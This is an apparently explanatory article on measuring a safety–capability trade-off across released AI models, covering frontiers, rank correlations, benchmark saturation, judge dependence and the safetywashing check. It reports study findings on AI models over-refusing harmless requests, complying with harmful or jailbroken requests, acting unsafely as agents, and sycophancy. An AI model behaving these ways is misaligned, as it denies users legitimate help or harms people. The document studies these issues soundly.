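# Is there a measurable trade-off between safety and capability across released AI models?

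## What a safety–capability frontier is and what would show that one exists

A safety–capability frontier is the set of AI models that no other model matches on both safety and capability and beats on at least one. Economists and engineers call such a set a Pareto frontier. In AI, the concept is a precise way to state a common complaint, that safer models are less capable or less useful and a developer must therefore pick a point on a curve between the two. Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument in *aiXamine*, a comparison of more than 120 language models. They write that stronger safety training systematically brings more refusals of harmless requests, which forces providers to choose between protection and utility. One model they cite scores 99.3 on safety but refuses one harmless request in three.

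Whether the complaint is right matters to anyone who buys, builds or regulates these systems. A hospital wants to know if the safer model will be worse at summarizing a case history. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes competitive pressure on developers to put speed ahead of risk management. That pressure is harder to resist if every gain in safety reduces capability. A regulator who sets a minimum safety standard needs to know how much capability, if any, users would lose as a result. If there is no trade-off, a model that falls short could have met the standard and been just as capable.

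### Models and benchmarks

Developers build a chat model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing, and picks up broad knowledge in the process. In post-training, people, or another AI model working from written principles, judge the model's answers, and the model is trained to give the kind of answer the judges prefer, including refusals of dangerous requests. Developers now also get much of their capability gain from post-training, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so the same stage can change both safety and capability scores.

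A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, so different models can be compared on the same test. A capability benchmark might consist of graduate-level science questions, and a safety benchmark of harmful requests that the model should refuse. Scores on either are an imperfect guide to how a model behaves after release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of an "evaluation gap" between test results and real-world utility or risk. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which the US standards agency NIST opened for comment until March 2026, says that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge".

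### Five invented models

Take five imaginary models. Each has a capability score out of 100 and a safety score, here the percentage of harmful requests it refuses.

| Model | Capability | Safety | Models that dominate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 40 | 95 | none |
| Birch | 60 | 90 | none |
| Cedar | 80 | 70 | none |
| Dogwood | 55 | 60 | Birch, Cedar, Elm |
| Elm | 75 | 65 | Cedar |

We can plot these models with capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical axis. One model dominates another if it scores at least as high on both measures and higher on at least one. Cedar dominates Elm by five points on each measure, and Birch dominates Dogwood by five points on capability and 30 on safety. No model dominates Ash, which is the least capable of the five but also the safest. The three models that no other model dominates, Ash, Birch and Cedar, form the frontier, which runs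 from the upper left of the plot to the lower right.

A buyer who cares only about these two measures has no reason to choose Dogwood or Elm, whatever weight each measure gets. The best choice among the other three depends on the weights. If safety counts three times as much as capability, Birch is best, with a weighted average of 82.5. If capability counts three times as much as safety, Cedar is best, with 77.5. Deniz and colleagues make the same point about real buyers, since a healthcare deployment and a coding assistant carry different risks. When they re-ranked their models under 10,000 random sets of weights, the broad tiers stayed the same but the order within each tier changed.

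### Why finding a frontier proves nothing

Any finite set of models has a frontier, because no model in the set can dominate the most capable one, or the safest of those tied for most capable. If the frontier includes models with different scores, the line through them must slope downward. The more capable of any two such models must be less safe, because otherwise it would dominate the other. This slope follows from the definition of a frontier and would appear even in data where no trade-off existed.

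Chance alone produces quite respectable frontiers. Suppose capability and safety had nothing to do with each other. Sort the models from most to least capable and go down the list. The *k*-th model is on the frontier only if it is the safest of the first *k*, and with unrelated scores the probability of that is 1/*k*. The expected size of the frontier for *n* models is therefore

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*,

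which grows roughly as the natural logarithm of *n*. That comes to 2.3 models out of five and 5.2 out of 100. For *d* unrelated measures, Ilienko and Jin (2026), in *Pareto points in growing dimensions*, give the approximation (log *n*)^(*d*−1)/(*d*−1)! for large *n*, and it grows faster with every measure added. With three measures the average for 100 models is already about 14. With 20, the chance that any of the 100 dominates any other is below 1 percent. A leaderboard with enough unrelated columns can put everybody on the frontier.

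The frontier's shape shows how much safety and capability trade off. If one model were best on both measures, the frontier would be a single point. If safety fell with every increase in capability, all the models would be on the frontier. Between those extremes, the steepness of the line matters. Moving from Ash to Birch adds 20 points of capability and loses five of safety, which many buyers would accept, while moving from Birch to Cedar adds another 20 points of capability but loses 20 of safety. The number of models far behind the line, as Dogwood is, also matters, because their developers could improve on one measure without giving up anything on the other. New releases can change the frontier too. Adding a sixth model, Fir, with a capability of 85 and a safety of 96, would eliminate the whole trade-off found among the first five.

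The shape of the frontier can vary greatly in real comparisons. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested open-weight models, which anyone can download, and recorded how often each refused harmless requests and complied with harmful ones. On one of their benchmarks, only Qwen-2.5-32B and Mistral-7B are undominated. Mistral-7B refuses 0.04% of harmless requests, compared with 0.17% for Qwen-2.5-32B, but it complies with 13.79% of harmful ones, while Qwen-2.5-32B complies with none. The two models form a frontier with the slope that any frontier must have, but hardly anyone would find it difficult to choose between them, because Mistral-7B's advantage on harmless requests is only 0.13 percentage points.

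Some authors instead check whether any models are both safe and helpful by their cut-offs. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), which tests models on national-security and public-safety requests adapted to South Korea, found no model with both harmful compliance below 15% and over-refusal below 2%. In *JMedEthicBench* (2026), which uses medical conversations in Japanese, most of the commercial models passed more than 85% of the safety tests and scored above 70% on helpfulness. Models specialized for medicine did worse on both than general models of similar size. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the papers use different prompts and cut-offs, and moving a cut-off can change whether any model meets it. *JMedEthicBench* does show that a model can do well on both measures, but it can't show that safety didn't reduce helpfulness, since the same models might have been even more helpful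 if they were less safe.

### Rank correlation

A frontier uses only the best models, but researchers often want a number that covers every model. They usually use Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the models on one measure with their order on the other. It ranges from +1, when the two orders are identical, to −1, when one is the reverse of the other. A value near 0 means that one order is little help in guessing the other.

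For *n* models without ties, the rank correlation is 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. The five invented models give −0.3, a weak tendency for more capable models to be less safe. Suppose we add two models, one scoring 20 on both measures and the other scoring 30 on both. The frontier doesn't move, because Ash dominates both new models, but the correlation rises to about +0.5. The sign of a correlation can therefore depend on which models are included, and a positive correlation across the whole market is compatible with a real trade-off among its leaders.

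### Three claims that people run together

"Safety costs capability" can mean at least three things, and the evidence for one is often no evidence for the others.

- **The training-cost claim:** making a given model safer costs that model capability. This is the alignment tax.
- **The refusal claim:** refusing more harmful requests means refusing more harmless ones.
- **The release claim:** among released models, the more capable are less safe.

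Deniz and colleagues use "safety tax" to mean extra refusals of harmless requests, while other papers use it to mean lost capability. A model that refuses a chemistry student's harmless question is less useful, but its capability may be unchanged.

Three invented cases, each with two models, show how the claims differ. Arrows separate scores before and after safety training, and the released model is the safety-trained version.

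| Case | Model | Capability | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the training-cost claim holds | P | 60 → 55 | 40% → 80% | 5% → 5% |
| | Q | 80 → 75 | 40% → 90% | 5% → 5% |
| Only the refusal claim holds | P | 60 → 60 | 40% → 80% | 5% → 10% |
| | Q | 80 → 80 | 40% → 90% | 5% → 15% |
| Only the release claim holds | P | 60 → 60 | 40% → 90% | 5% → 5% |
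| | Q | 80 → 80 | 40% → 80% | 5% → 5% |

In the top case, safety training lowers both models' capability by five points, yet Q is still more capable and safer than P, perhaps because its developer had more money for both. Somebody who saw only the released models would conclude that safety training doesn't reduce capability. In the middle case, safety training leaves capability unchanged but makes the models refuse more of users' requests. In the bottom case, safety training has no drawbacks, and the more capable model is less safe only because its developer did less of it.

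People who answer test questions quickly also tend to answer them more accurately, but any one person who hurries makes more mistakes. Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues (2013) use this example in *Simpson's paradox in psychological science* to show that a correlation across people can be reversed within each person. The same problem applies to released models. They have different budgets, data and makers, so a scatter plot of them can't show how any one model would have turned out under different training.

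### What data would test each claim

Testing the training-cost claim requires two versions of the same model, one with safety training and one without, and a capability test for both. Developers seldom release such pairs, so outsiders have to approximate them. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) does this by altering the weights of four large open-weight models to remove a single internal direction associated with refusal, which disables refusals and leaves most other abilities in place. This substitute is incomplete because if safety training had damaged a skill unrelated to refusing, the altered copy would have the same damage and the comparison would miss it.

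Another approach is to train the same model in several ways and compare the results. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) did this for AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. Across all the training set-ups, safety and helpfulness fell along one downward line, and a straight-line fit accounted for 77% of the variation (R² = 0.77). Training for both at once only moved the agent to another point on the line. This looks like strong support for a trade-off, but helpfulness is closer to usefulness than to capability. The training data also included behavior that scored highly on both, such as gathering information and then offering the user clear options without acting on them, so a better balance was possible but these training methods did not achieve it.

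Testing the refusal claim requires giving the same models a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones. If a developer lowers only a model's threshold, meaning how suspicious a request must look before the model refuses it, the refusal rates for both sets will rise or stay the same. But models also differ in discrimination, which is how well they tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and a model that is better at this can refuse more of the harmful requests and fewer of the harmless ones. The claim is therefore nearly true by definition when only the threshold changes, but it is an open empirical question when comparing different models, or one model before and after retraining.

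The release claim is the easiest to get data for. The test takes a capability score and a safety score for many released models and computes the rank correlation between them. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) applied a version of this test to dozens of models. A negative correlation means that the more capable models did worse on safety. A high positive correlation is harder to interpret, because the safety benchmark may just be measuring capability. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily models take unsafe actions when working as agents, found only a weak correlation with a popular capability rating. Gemini 2.5 Pro, near the top of that rating, was among the models most prone to act unsafely, while Claude 4 Sonnet, also highly rated, was much less so.

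*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) shows how fragile such correlations are. The correlation between capability and a misalignment measure was −0.45 among its original 21 models, +0.54 among six models added later, and −0.16 across all 40 in the final pool. Within single organizations, the correlations between capability and safety varied in sign and averaged near zero. A single figure from one set of models is therefore weak evidence for or against the release claim. Even a negative correlation between capability and safety in every set would not show whether developers had to give up safety for capability or did so without needing to.

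## Choosing the measures of capability and of safety

The choice of capability and safety scores can determine the result of a comparison. Some safety measures get worse as capability rises and others get better, because of what they count.

### Measuring capability

The simplest capability score is a model's result on a single benchmark. Readers can see exactly what it tests, and the results are easy to find. Almost all the leading developers publish results on the same few tests, such as GPQA (graduate-level science) and SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software), according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. But one benchmark covers a narrow skill, and it stops separating the best models once they all get nearly everything right, which researchers call saturation. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks that found high or very high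 saturation in 29 of them.

An average over several benchmarks covers more skills than a single benchmark. But *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) points out that it also treats every question as equally informative, so a question that every model gets right counts as much as one that only the best can answer. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) avoids this by ignoring any question that the three most capable models all answer correctly. Averages are even worse when models have taken different tests. Suppose one model scores 90% on an easy test and 50% on a hard one, for an average of 70%. A weaker model that scores 80% on the easy test and hasn't taken the hard one would have a higher average, 80%.

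A fitted index solves that problem by estimating how hard each benchmark is. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark as

1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*))),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* is its slope, meaning how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Two of the benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. As capability goes from 140 to 150, the expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. Epoch estimates all these quantities together, so two models can get comparable scores without having taken the same tests. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130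 and GPT-5 at 150, and gives every other model a range that should contain its true value with 90% probability. If the ranges of two models overlap heavily, neither has clearly beaten the other.

The order of the models on this index seems fairly reliable. *Messier* (2026) built a similar scale from records of AI agents attempting tasks, and its ranking of 74 models had a correlation of 0.84 with Epoch's. The distances between models are less meaningful. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where the size of a step depends on the statistical assumptions. Domination and rank correlation use only the order, so this problem doesn't affect them, but it does affect any statement about how steep a frontier is.

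Other weaknesses matter more for a comparison with safety. *Frontier Lag* (2026) notes that Epoch uses each model's best result across settings, such as how long the model thinks before answering. Safety scores usually come from one setting, so a point on the plot can combine the capability of one configuration with the safety of another. Epoch AI also admits in *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* that coverage of smaller models is "spottier". A single number can hide differences between skills, so *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* fits four numbers instead. For a study of coding agents, Epoch's separate software engineering index would be a better choice than the general one. Ren and colleagues summarized capability with the first principal component, the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation among models.

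User-preference ratings come from sites such as Chatbot Arena, which show a person two anonymous answers to their own question and ask which is better. The votes produce ratings like those in chess, where the gap between two models' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. These ratings reflect what people want from an answer, including clarity and tone, which exam-style benchmarks miss. But a person who gets a refusal will usually vote for the other answer. If the safety measure also counts refusals as safe, refusing raises a model's safety score and lowers its capability score, so a trade-off can appear between two equally capable models.

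### Why usefulness is a different axis

A model may be able to answer a question correctly and still refuse to, so a more capable model can be less useful. Suppose model X refuses 10% of requests and answers 90% of the rest correctly, while model Y refuses 2% and answers 85% of the rest correctly. X is more capable, but its users get correct answers to 81% of their requests, compared with about 83% for Y's users.

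*SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) tested 24 models on factual questions and on harmless questions that sound dangerous. Claude 3.5 and Grok 4 each gave wrong answers to about 9% of the factual questions, but Grok 4 answered 99.6% of the harmless questions and Claude 3.5 only 67.8%. Ordinary users would notice a smaller difference, since most of their questions don't sound dangerous. The difference would hardly affect scores on standard capability benchmarks, because few of their questions prompt a refusal. Plotting safety against usefulness therefore gives evidence about the refusal claim, and plotting it against capability gives evidence about the release claim.

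### What safety scores record

Researchers use "safety" for at least five things. The most common is **compliance with harmful requests** that the tester does not try to disguise.

**Resistance to adversarial prompts** is harder to achieve than refusal of plain harmful requests, because the attacker disguises or rewrites the request to get past the model's refusals. The same benchmark can be used to test either one. The original version of HarmBench, a popular set of harmful requests, wraps each request in 16 attack methods, whereas the HELM Safety leaderboard puts the same requests directly, according to Stanford AIMS's *HarmBench* page. A HarmBench score from HELM therefore measures only whether a model complies with plain requests. Scores for resistance also depend on how many attempts the attacker gets. In a table that Ulurmak and Kurban compiled from public reports, Claude Opus 4.5 scores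 0.95 for robustness against a single attack but 0.37 when the attacker has a hundred tries. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) tested four leading models under identical conditions and found a more than hundredfold spread in what it would cost to defeat their safeguards.

Tests of **honesty** often measure knowledge. In SSP-Bench, the share of factual questions without a wrong answer rises from 46.4% for the smallest Gemma 3 model to 85.6% for the largest. A safety score based on those questions would rise with capability even if every model were equally honest. Tests that reward a model for admitting ignorance come closer to measuring honesty. For one such test, AA-Omniscience, Stanford HAI reports hallucination rates from 22% to 94% across 26 models. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model, has a rate of 26%, compared with 61% for the larger Claude Opus 4.6.

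*PropensityBench* measures **harmful choices by agents**, which are closer to what worries people about recent models. A weak model can look safe on this measure because it can't use the tools well enough to do harm. Running harmless versions of the same tasks shows whether the model could have done the harmful ones.

The last kind is **dangerous knowledge**, such as chemistry that would help someone make a weapon. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, from the research group FAR.AI, measured both this knowledge and compliance with dangerous requests in four models from 2024.

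| Model | Dangerous-chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests fulfilled |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | under 15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | under 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | under 15% |

A model that knows more chemistry will answer more questions about dangerous chemistry correctly. If each right answer counts against safety, the most knowledgeable models will score as the least safe, and a plot of safety against any chemistry benchmark will slope downward whatever the developers did about safety. By that measure o1 and GPT-4o are equally unsafe, although GPT-4o fulfilled at least three times as many dangerous requests. A developer can weaken the link between knowledge and measured safety by removing dangerous material from the training data, but most of the link will remain because the same chemistry has legitimate uses. Dangerous knowledge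 belongs in a risk assessment rather than in a measure of safety, because it indicates how much harm a model could do if its safeguards failed.

### Saturation

HELM Safety is one of the few safety leaderboards that run the same tests on many developers' models. It launched with five benchmarks and 24 models (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) and now covers 81 models. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, collected these scores from the leaderboard in November 2025. A score of 1 is perfect.

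| Test | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick | DeepSeek R1 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| SimpleSafetyTests (blunt requests about severe harms) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| BBQ (social bias) | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Anthropic Red Team (adversarial conversations) | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
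| XSTest (harmless requests that sound dangerous, and harmful lookalikes) | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Average | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.84 |

GPT-5 beats Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 0.98 to 0.97 on average, which would be enough for it to dominate Claude if it were also more capable. But a difference that small means little. Stanford AIMS's *XSTest* page lists 450 prompts, so a model with a true score of 0.96 could easily score anywhere from 0.94 to 0.98 on another set of similar prompts. All six models score between 0.95 and 0.99 on XSTest.

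HarmBench is the only one of the five tests in HELM Safety on which the six models differ much, and it accounts for four-fifths of the gap between the averages of GPT-5 and Grok 4. Comparing these models by their HELM Safety averages therefore mostly means comparing them on HarmBench. A saturated safety score can also hide a trade-off, because if all the leading models score about 0.97, safety can't appear to fall with capability. The models still differ on harder tests such as HELM AIR, from the same group at Stanford, where the averages that the Future of Life Institute collected range from 0.40 for Grok 4 to 0.93 for GPT-5.

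### Construct mixing

Deniz and colleagues designed SSP-Bench to avoid saturation by writing new prompts for each version of the test. For the safety part, a language model writes harmful prompts based on a database of real AI incidents. A panel of small models responds to each prompt, and the results are used to steer the language model toward topics that are neither too easy nor too hard. The researchers then run the candidate prompts on a second panel and favor those that are difficult and that distinguish between the models, since a prompt that every model refuses doesn't help rank them. They run the final test on a further 24 models.

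The safest and least safe of those 24 models were 47.7 percentage points apart, compared with 14.1 on aiXamine, the older leaderboard the researchers used as a baseline. Gemini 3 fell from 93.1% to 55.5%, while Qwen3.5-27B rose from 85.6% to 99.1%. Some of the wider spread comes from choosing prompts on which models differ, so the gaps probably exaggerate the differences users would see. The models' ranking is more informative and hardly changed when the researchers generated the test three times.

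They compared that order with aiXamine's using Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau was −0.016, so the rankings agreed on about half the pairs, as two random rankings would. aiXamine's safety score averages nine tests. Seven check whether the model refuses harmful requests, and two run its answers through content-moderation filters, which look for offensive or harmful language. When the researchers dropped the two moderation tests, tau rose to 0.670, which means the rankings agreed on about five pairs in six.

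Two of the nine tests distorted the old ranking. The researchers' explanation is that models that refuse a lot produce little text for the filters to score, and so get low moderation scores. That is odd, since a refusal should contain nothing for a filter to flag. Saturation probably explains much of the distortion, because when most of the tests in an average give nearly every model the same high score, the remaining tests decide the order. The Qwen 3.5 models refused 98–99% of the new harmful prompts but scored only about 42% on one of the moderation tests, which was enough to put them at the bottom of the old ranking.

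Deniz and colleagues also found a form of construct mixing in HELM Safety. Its XSTest column, which gives credit for answering harmless requests, had a tau of −0.511 with their safety ranking across ten shared models. This had little effect on the overall score. HELM's published average had a tau of 0.600 with the same ranking, and an average of only its refusal tests, including XSTest, was slightly lower at 0.511. Even the full aiXamine average reached 0.467 on these ten models, none of which are from the Qwen family. Mixing different kinds of safety doesn't always ruin a ranking, but readers can't tell from the average whether it has.

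### Judge dependence

Safety tests produce too many answers for people to read, so researchers usually use another language model, the judge, to classify each answer as harmful or not. Al Hasan and Biswas used two judges from different developers to grade the same answers from 21 models. The two sets of grades matched almost perfectly on over-refusal (a correlation of 0.990) but much less closely on harmful compliance (0.356). On one benchmark, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 0.11% of harmful requests according to one judge and 1.12% according to the other. The grades differed mostly on answers that gave partial help or added a warning before complying.

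By contrast, Deniz and colleagues found that two judges ranked the models in much the same order, with a tau of 0.865. This was despite the second judge raising the average share of safe answers from 75.1% to 96.0%, partly because it had no category for harms such as harassment and manipulation. The studies probably differ because most of the models that Al Hasan and Biswas tested rarely comply with harmful requests, so a few disputed answers can reorder them, whereas SSP-Bench uses prompts that produce larger differences between models. The SSP-Bench figures need some care, however, because the paper gives Gemma-3-27B a safe rate of 85.5% in its main results and 13.5% in the comparison of judges, and attributes both to the same judge.

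A harmful compliance rate therefore means little without the name of the judge, and rates from papers that use different judges aren't directly comparable. Some newer tests use several judges. FORTRESS, Scale Labs' test of national-security and public-safety risks, gives a panel of judges a separate grading guide for each prompt. It also pairs every adversarial prompt with a harmless one, so the same test can measure over-refusal.

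### Missing data

Developers publish far fewer comparable results on safety than on capability. Stanford HAI looked for published results from seven leading models on nine safety and responsibility benchmarks and found that most were missing. Only Claude Opus 4.5 had results on more than two of the benchmarks. Developers also run their own safety tests, but outsiders can rarely compare the results. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that the documentation for open-weight models frequently warns of possible harmful content without describing any test or any failure.

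The most valuable data are the most often missing. Ulurmak and Kurban tried to fill in seven measures for ten models from public sources and had to estimate 13 of the 70 values. They found capability data for all ten models but repeated-attack results for only two. Independent leaderboards also have gaps. The Future of Life Institute picked models from eight developers, but in November 2025 HELM Safety had no scores for those from two of them, Z.ai and Alibaba.

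Missing scores can bias a comparison as well as shrink it. If developers publish only the results that make them look good, the models left in the data will look safer than the market as a whole. Estimating the missing values is also risky, because an estimate based on how similarly capable models behave will create a link between capability and safety, which is what the comparison is supposed to test.

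### With or without safeguards

*Mind the Mitigation Gap* argues that developers should test each model both before and after adding safeguards. A test without safeguards shows what the model could do if someone stole it or got around its refusals, and a test with them shows whether they work. The two can give very different impressions, because a model may look safe only because it is too weak to be dangerous, or only because it refuses, in which case it is safe only as long as its refusals hold. In the reports for models such as o1 and Claude 3.5, OpenAI gave both kinds of results, Anthropic gave results only for versions trained to refuse less, and Google gave only results with safeguards.

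When released models are compared, both the safety and capability scores should come from the version with safeguards, because that is what people use. A filter that blocks biology questions may make a model safer, but it also makes the model less useful to a biology student, and a capability test on the model without the filter would miss that loss. HELM Safety runs at least two of its tests without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer adds to every conversation), so its scores may not match how the models behave in a chat app.

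Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can skip the developer's filters and train away its refusals, so the model without these safeguards is in effect released too and needs its own test. The safety benchmark AILuminate has separate results for models with and without external filters, but Stanford HAI warns against comparing the two groups, which contain different models.

### A checklist for choosing two axes

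1. Decide which claim to test before choosing the measures. For the refusal claim, keep the harmful compliance rate and the over-refusal rate as separate scores, although SSP-Bench found them to be closely linked.
2. Use a fitted index for capability if the models have taken different tests, and repeat the comparison with a second capability score.
3. Choose one kind of safety. If a published average mixes several kinds, go back to the separate tests.
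4. Reject any safety measure that a more capable model must do better or worse on because of what it counts. This rules out dangerous knowledge and most tests of factual accuracy.
5. Check that the best models differ by more than chance. With *n* prompts and a score of *p*, the margin of error is about 2√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) for one model, and about 1.4 times that for the difference between two.
6. Use the same judge for every model, then grade the answers again with a judge from another developer and see if the order changes.
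7. Take both scores from the same version of the model, with the same safeguards and thinking time, and give attackers the same number of attempts on every model.
8. List the models with missing scores, and never estimate a missing safety score from capability.

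## Checking whether a safety score only restates capability

A safety test can depend on capability even when its questions don't make this obvious. Ren and colleagues proposed a check that uses only the scores. It gives each model one number for capability, then compares the models' order on that number with their order on the safety test. If the two orders nearly match, a developer can raise the safety score just by training a larger model and then advertise the gain as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. Such a score also can't show whether there is a trade-off, because plotting it against capability is close to plotting capability against itself, and the plot will slope upward even if making a model safer reduces its capability.

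### The principal-component method

The calculation has five steps.

1. Put the scores in a matrix, with a row for each model and a column for each capability benchmark.
2. Standardize each column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Otherwise the benchmarks with the widest spread of scores would count for the most.
3. Find the first principal component. This is the set of weights, one per benchmark, that makes the models' weighted sums vary as much as possible, given that the squares of the weights add up to 1.
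4. Use each model's weighted sum as its capability score.
5. Express the safety test so that higher means safer, and compute Spearman's rank correlation between it and the capability score.

The weights are the leading eigenvector of the benchmarks' correlation matrix. A benchmark gets a large weight if it correlates strongly with the others and almost no weight if it correlates with none of them.

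Four invented models and three benchmarks are enough to show the arithmetic.

| Model | Knowledge | Math | Reasoning | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juniper | 40 | 10 | 65 | −1.82 |
| Larch | 50 | 30 | 60 | −1.28 |
| Maple | 60 | 70 | 70 | 1.28 |
| Oak | 70 | 50 | 75 | 1.82 |

The knowledge column has a mean of 55 and a standard deviation of 11.2, so Juniper's 40 becomes −1.34. Its math and reasoning scores become −1.34 and −0.45. Knowledge correlates at 0.8 with each of the other two benchmarks, which correlate at 0.6 with each other. Knowledge therefore gets the largest weight, 0.61, and the others get 0.56 each. Juniper's capability score is

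0.61 × (−1.34) + 0.56 × (−1.34) + 0.56 × (−0.45) = −1.82.

The component accounts for 82% of the variance in the standardized scores, compared with the 33% it would account for if the three benchmarks were unrelated. A capability score of 0 is the average of these four models, so the scores only show how the four compare with each other.

Now suppose the same models take three safety tests.

| | Test A | Test B | Test C |
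|---|---|---|---|
| Juniper | 50 | 90 | 70 |
| Larch | 60 | 80 | 90 |
| Maple | 80 | 60 | 60 |
| Oak | 75 | 65 | 80 |
| Correlation with capability | +0.8 | −0.8 | 0 |
| Models on the frontier | Maple, Oak | Juniper, Larch, Oak | Larch, Oak |

On test A, the two models on the frontier differ by only five points of safety, and Juniper and Larch are worse than both on each measure. If the correlation were exactly +1, the most capable model would also be the safest and would be alone on the frontier, so a high positive correlation leaves no visible trade-off. The results on test B fit a trade-off, since a buyer who moves from Juniper to Oak gains capability but loses 25 points of safety. On test C, two models are on the frontier, about as many as would be expected by chance.

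Four models are far too few for a real comparison. If their safety order were random, there would still be a one-in-three chance of a correlation of 0.8 or stronger, positive or negative.

### Results for open-weight models

Ren and colleagues applied the method to 27 base models, which have only been pretrained, and 26 chat models. All were open-weight, and they ranged from Qwen-1.5 with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to Falcon with 180 billion. The capability score combined results from twelve benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics.

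The first principal component explained 78.3% of the variance among the base models and 70.8% among the chat models. If the twelve benchmarks were uncorrelated, it would have explained about 8%. The share is high because models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on the others. For *b* benchmarks with an average correlation of *r*, the share is roughly (1 + (*b* − 1)*r*)/*b*, which gives 70% for the chat models' average correlation of 0.675.

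Other researchers have also found that models' scores on different capability benchmarks are correlated. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor explained 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two earlier studies in which the average correlations between benchmarks were 0.56 and 0.73. Among Ren and colleagues' base models, the capability score also had a rank correlation of 0.965 with the computing power used in training, which doesn't depend on the choice of benchmarks.

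The table gives some of their correlations between capability and safety. They print correlations as percentages, so the 0.787 for MT-Bench is 78.7% in their paper. A positive correlation means that more capable models tended to get safer scores.

| Test | What it measures | Chat models | Base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | understanding of long texts | 0.888 | 0.905 |
| ETHICS | recognizing what is morally acceptable | 0.822 | 0.703 |
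| TruthfulQA (multiple choice) | avoiding common misconceptions | 0.812 | 0.697 |
| MT-Bench | quality of conversation | 0.787 | 0.642 |
| GPQA | graduate-level science | 0.777 | 0.804 |
| Chatbot Arena | user preference | 0.621 | not tested |
| HarmBench, plain requests | not complying with harmful requests | −0.182 | −0.655 |
| HarmBench, human-written jailbreaks | the same, with prompts designed to defeat refusals | −0.314 | −0.792 |
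| MACHIAVELLI | avoiding harmful choices in text adventure games | −0.499 | −0.483 |
| Sycophancy | not repeating the user's own opinion back | −0.668 | −0.656 |
| WMDP | lacking knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | −0.886 | −0.906 |

Ren and colleagues compare these correlations with the 0.815 correlation between the math sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams meant to measure the same thing. They call any correlation below 0.40 low. That is a sensible threshold, because two unrelated rankings of 26 models would have a correlation between about −0.39 and +0.39 in 95% of cases. The true uncertainty is greater, since eight of the chat models are different sizes of Qwen-1.5 and so aren't independent of one another.

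About half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with capability. Some of these hardly test safety. GPQA was counted as a safety benchmark because researchers use it to study scalable oversight, the supervision of AI systems that know more than their supervisors, but developers report it as a capability benchmark. Chatbot Arena was counted as a test of alignment with human preferences, but *PropensityBench* uses ratings from the same site to measure capability.

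Ren and colleagues tentatively suggest that the results depend on whether a test measures knowledge or behavior. ETHICS tests whether a model can recognize a wrong act, which takes knowledge, while MACHIAVELLI measures what a model does when a harmful choice would help it win. Ren and colleagues also warn against relying on such distinctions without measuring, and their own data show that two similar-sounding kinds of robustness can correlate differently with capability. ANLI, a set of language problems that people wrote to fool older models, tests robustness to tricky wording and has a correlation of 0.815 with capability, while tests of robustness to jailbreaks have correlations from −0.284 to −0.428.

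The paper describes MACHIAVELLI's correlation of −0.499 as low. That makes sense for detecting safetywashing, because nobody can pass off a more capable model as a safer one if its safety score has fallen. But the result is one of the most interesting in the table for a search for trade-offs, because it means that more capable models tended to score lower on safety.

A negative correlation can have causes other than a trade-off. WMDP counts knowledge as dangerous, so its correlation with capability was bound to be negative. The sycophancy result is almost the same in base models as in chat models, so the presence or absence of safety training can't explain it. Perhaps larger models are better at working out what a user wants to hear. If so, capability makes sycophancy worse, but correcting sycophancy wouldn't necessarily make a model less capable.

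### Whether the correlation reflects developers' effort

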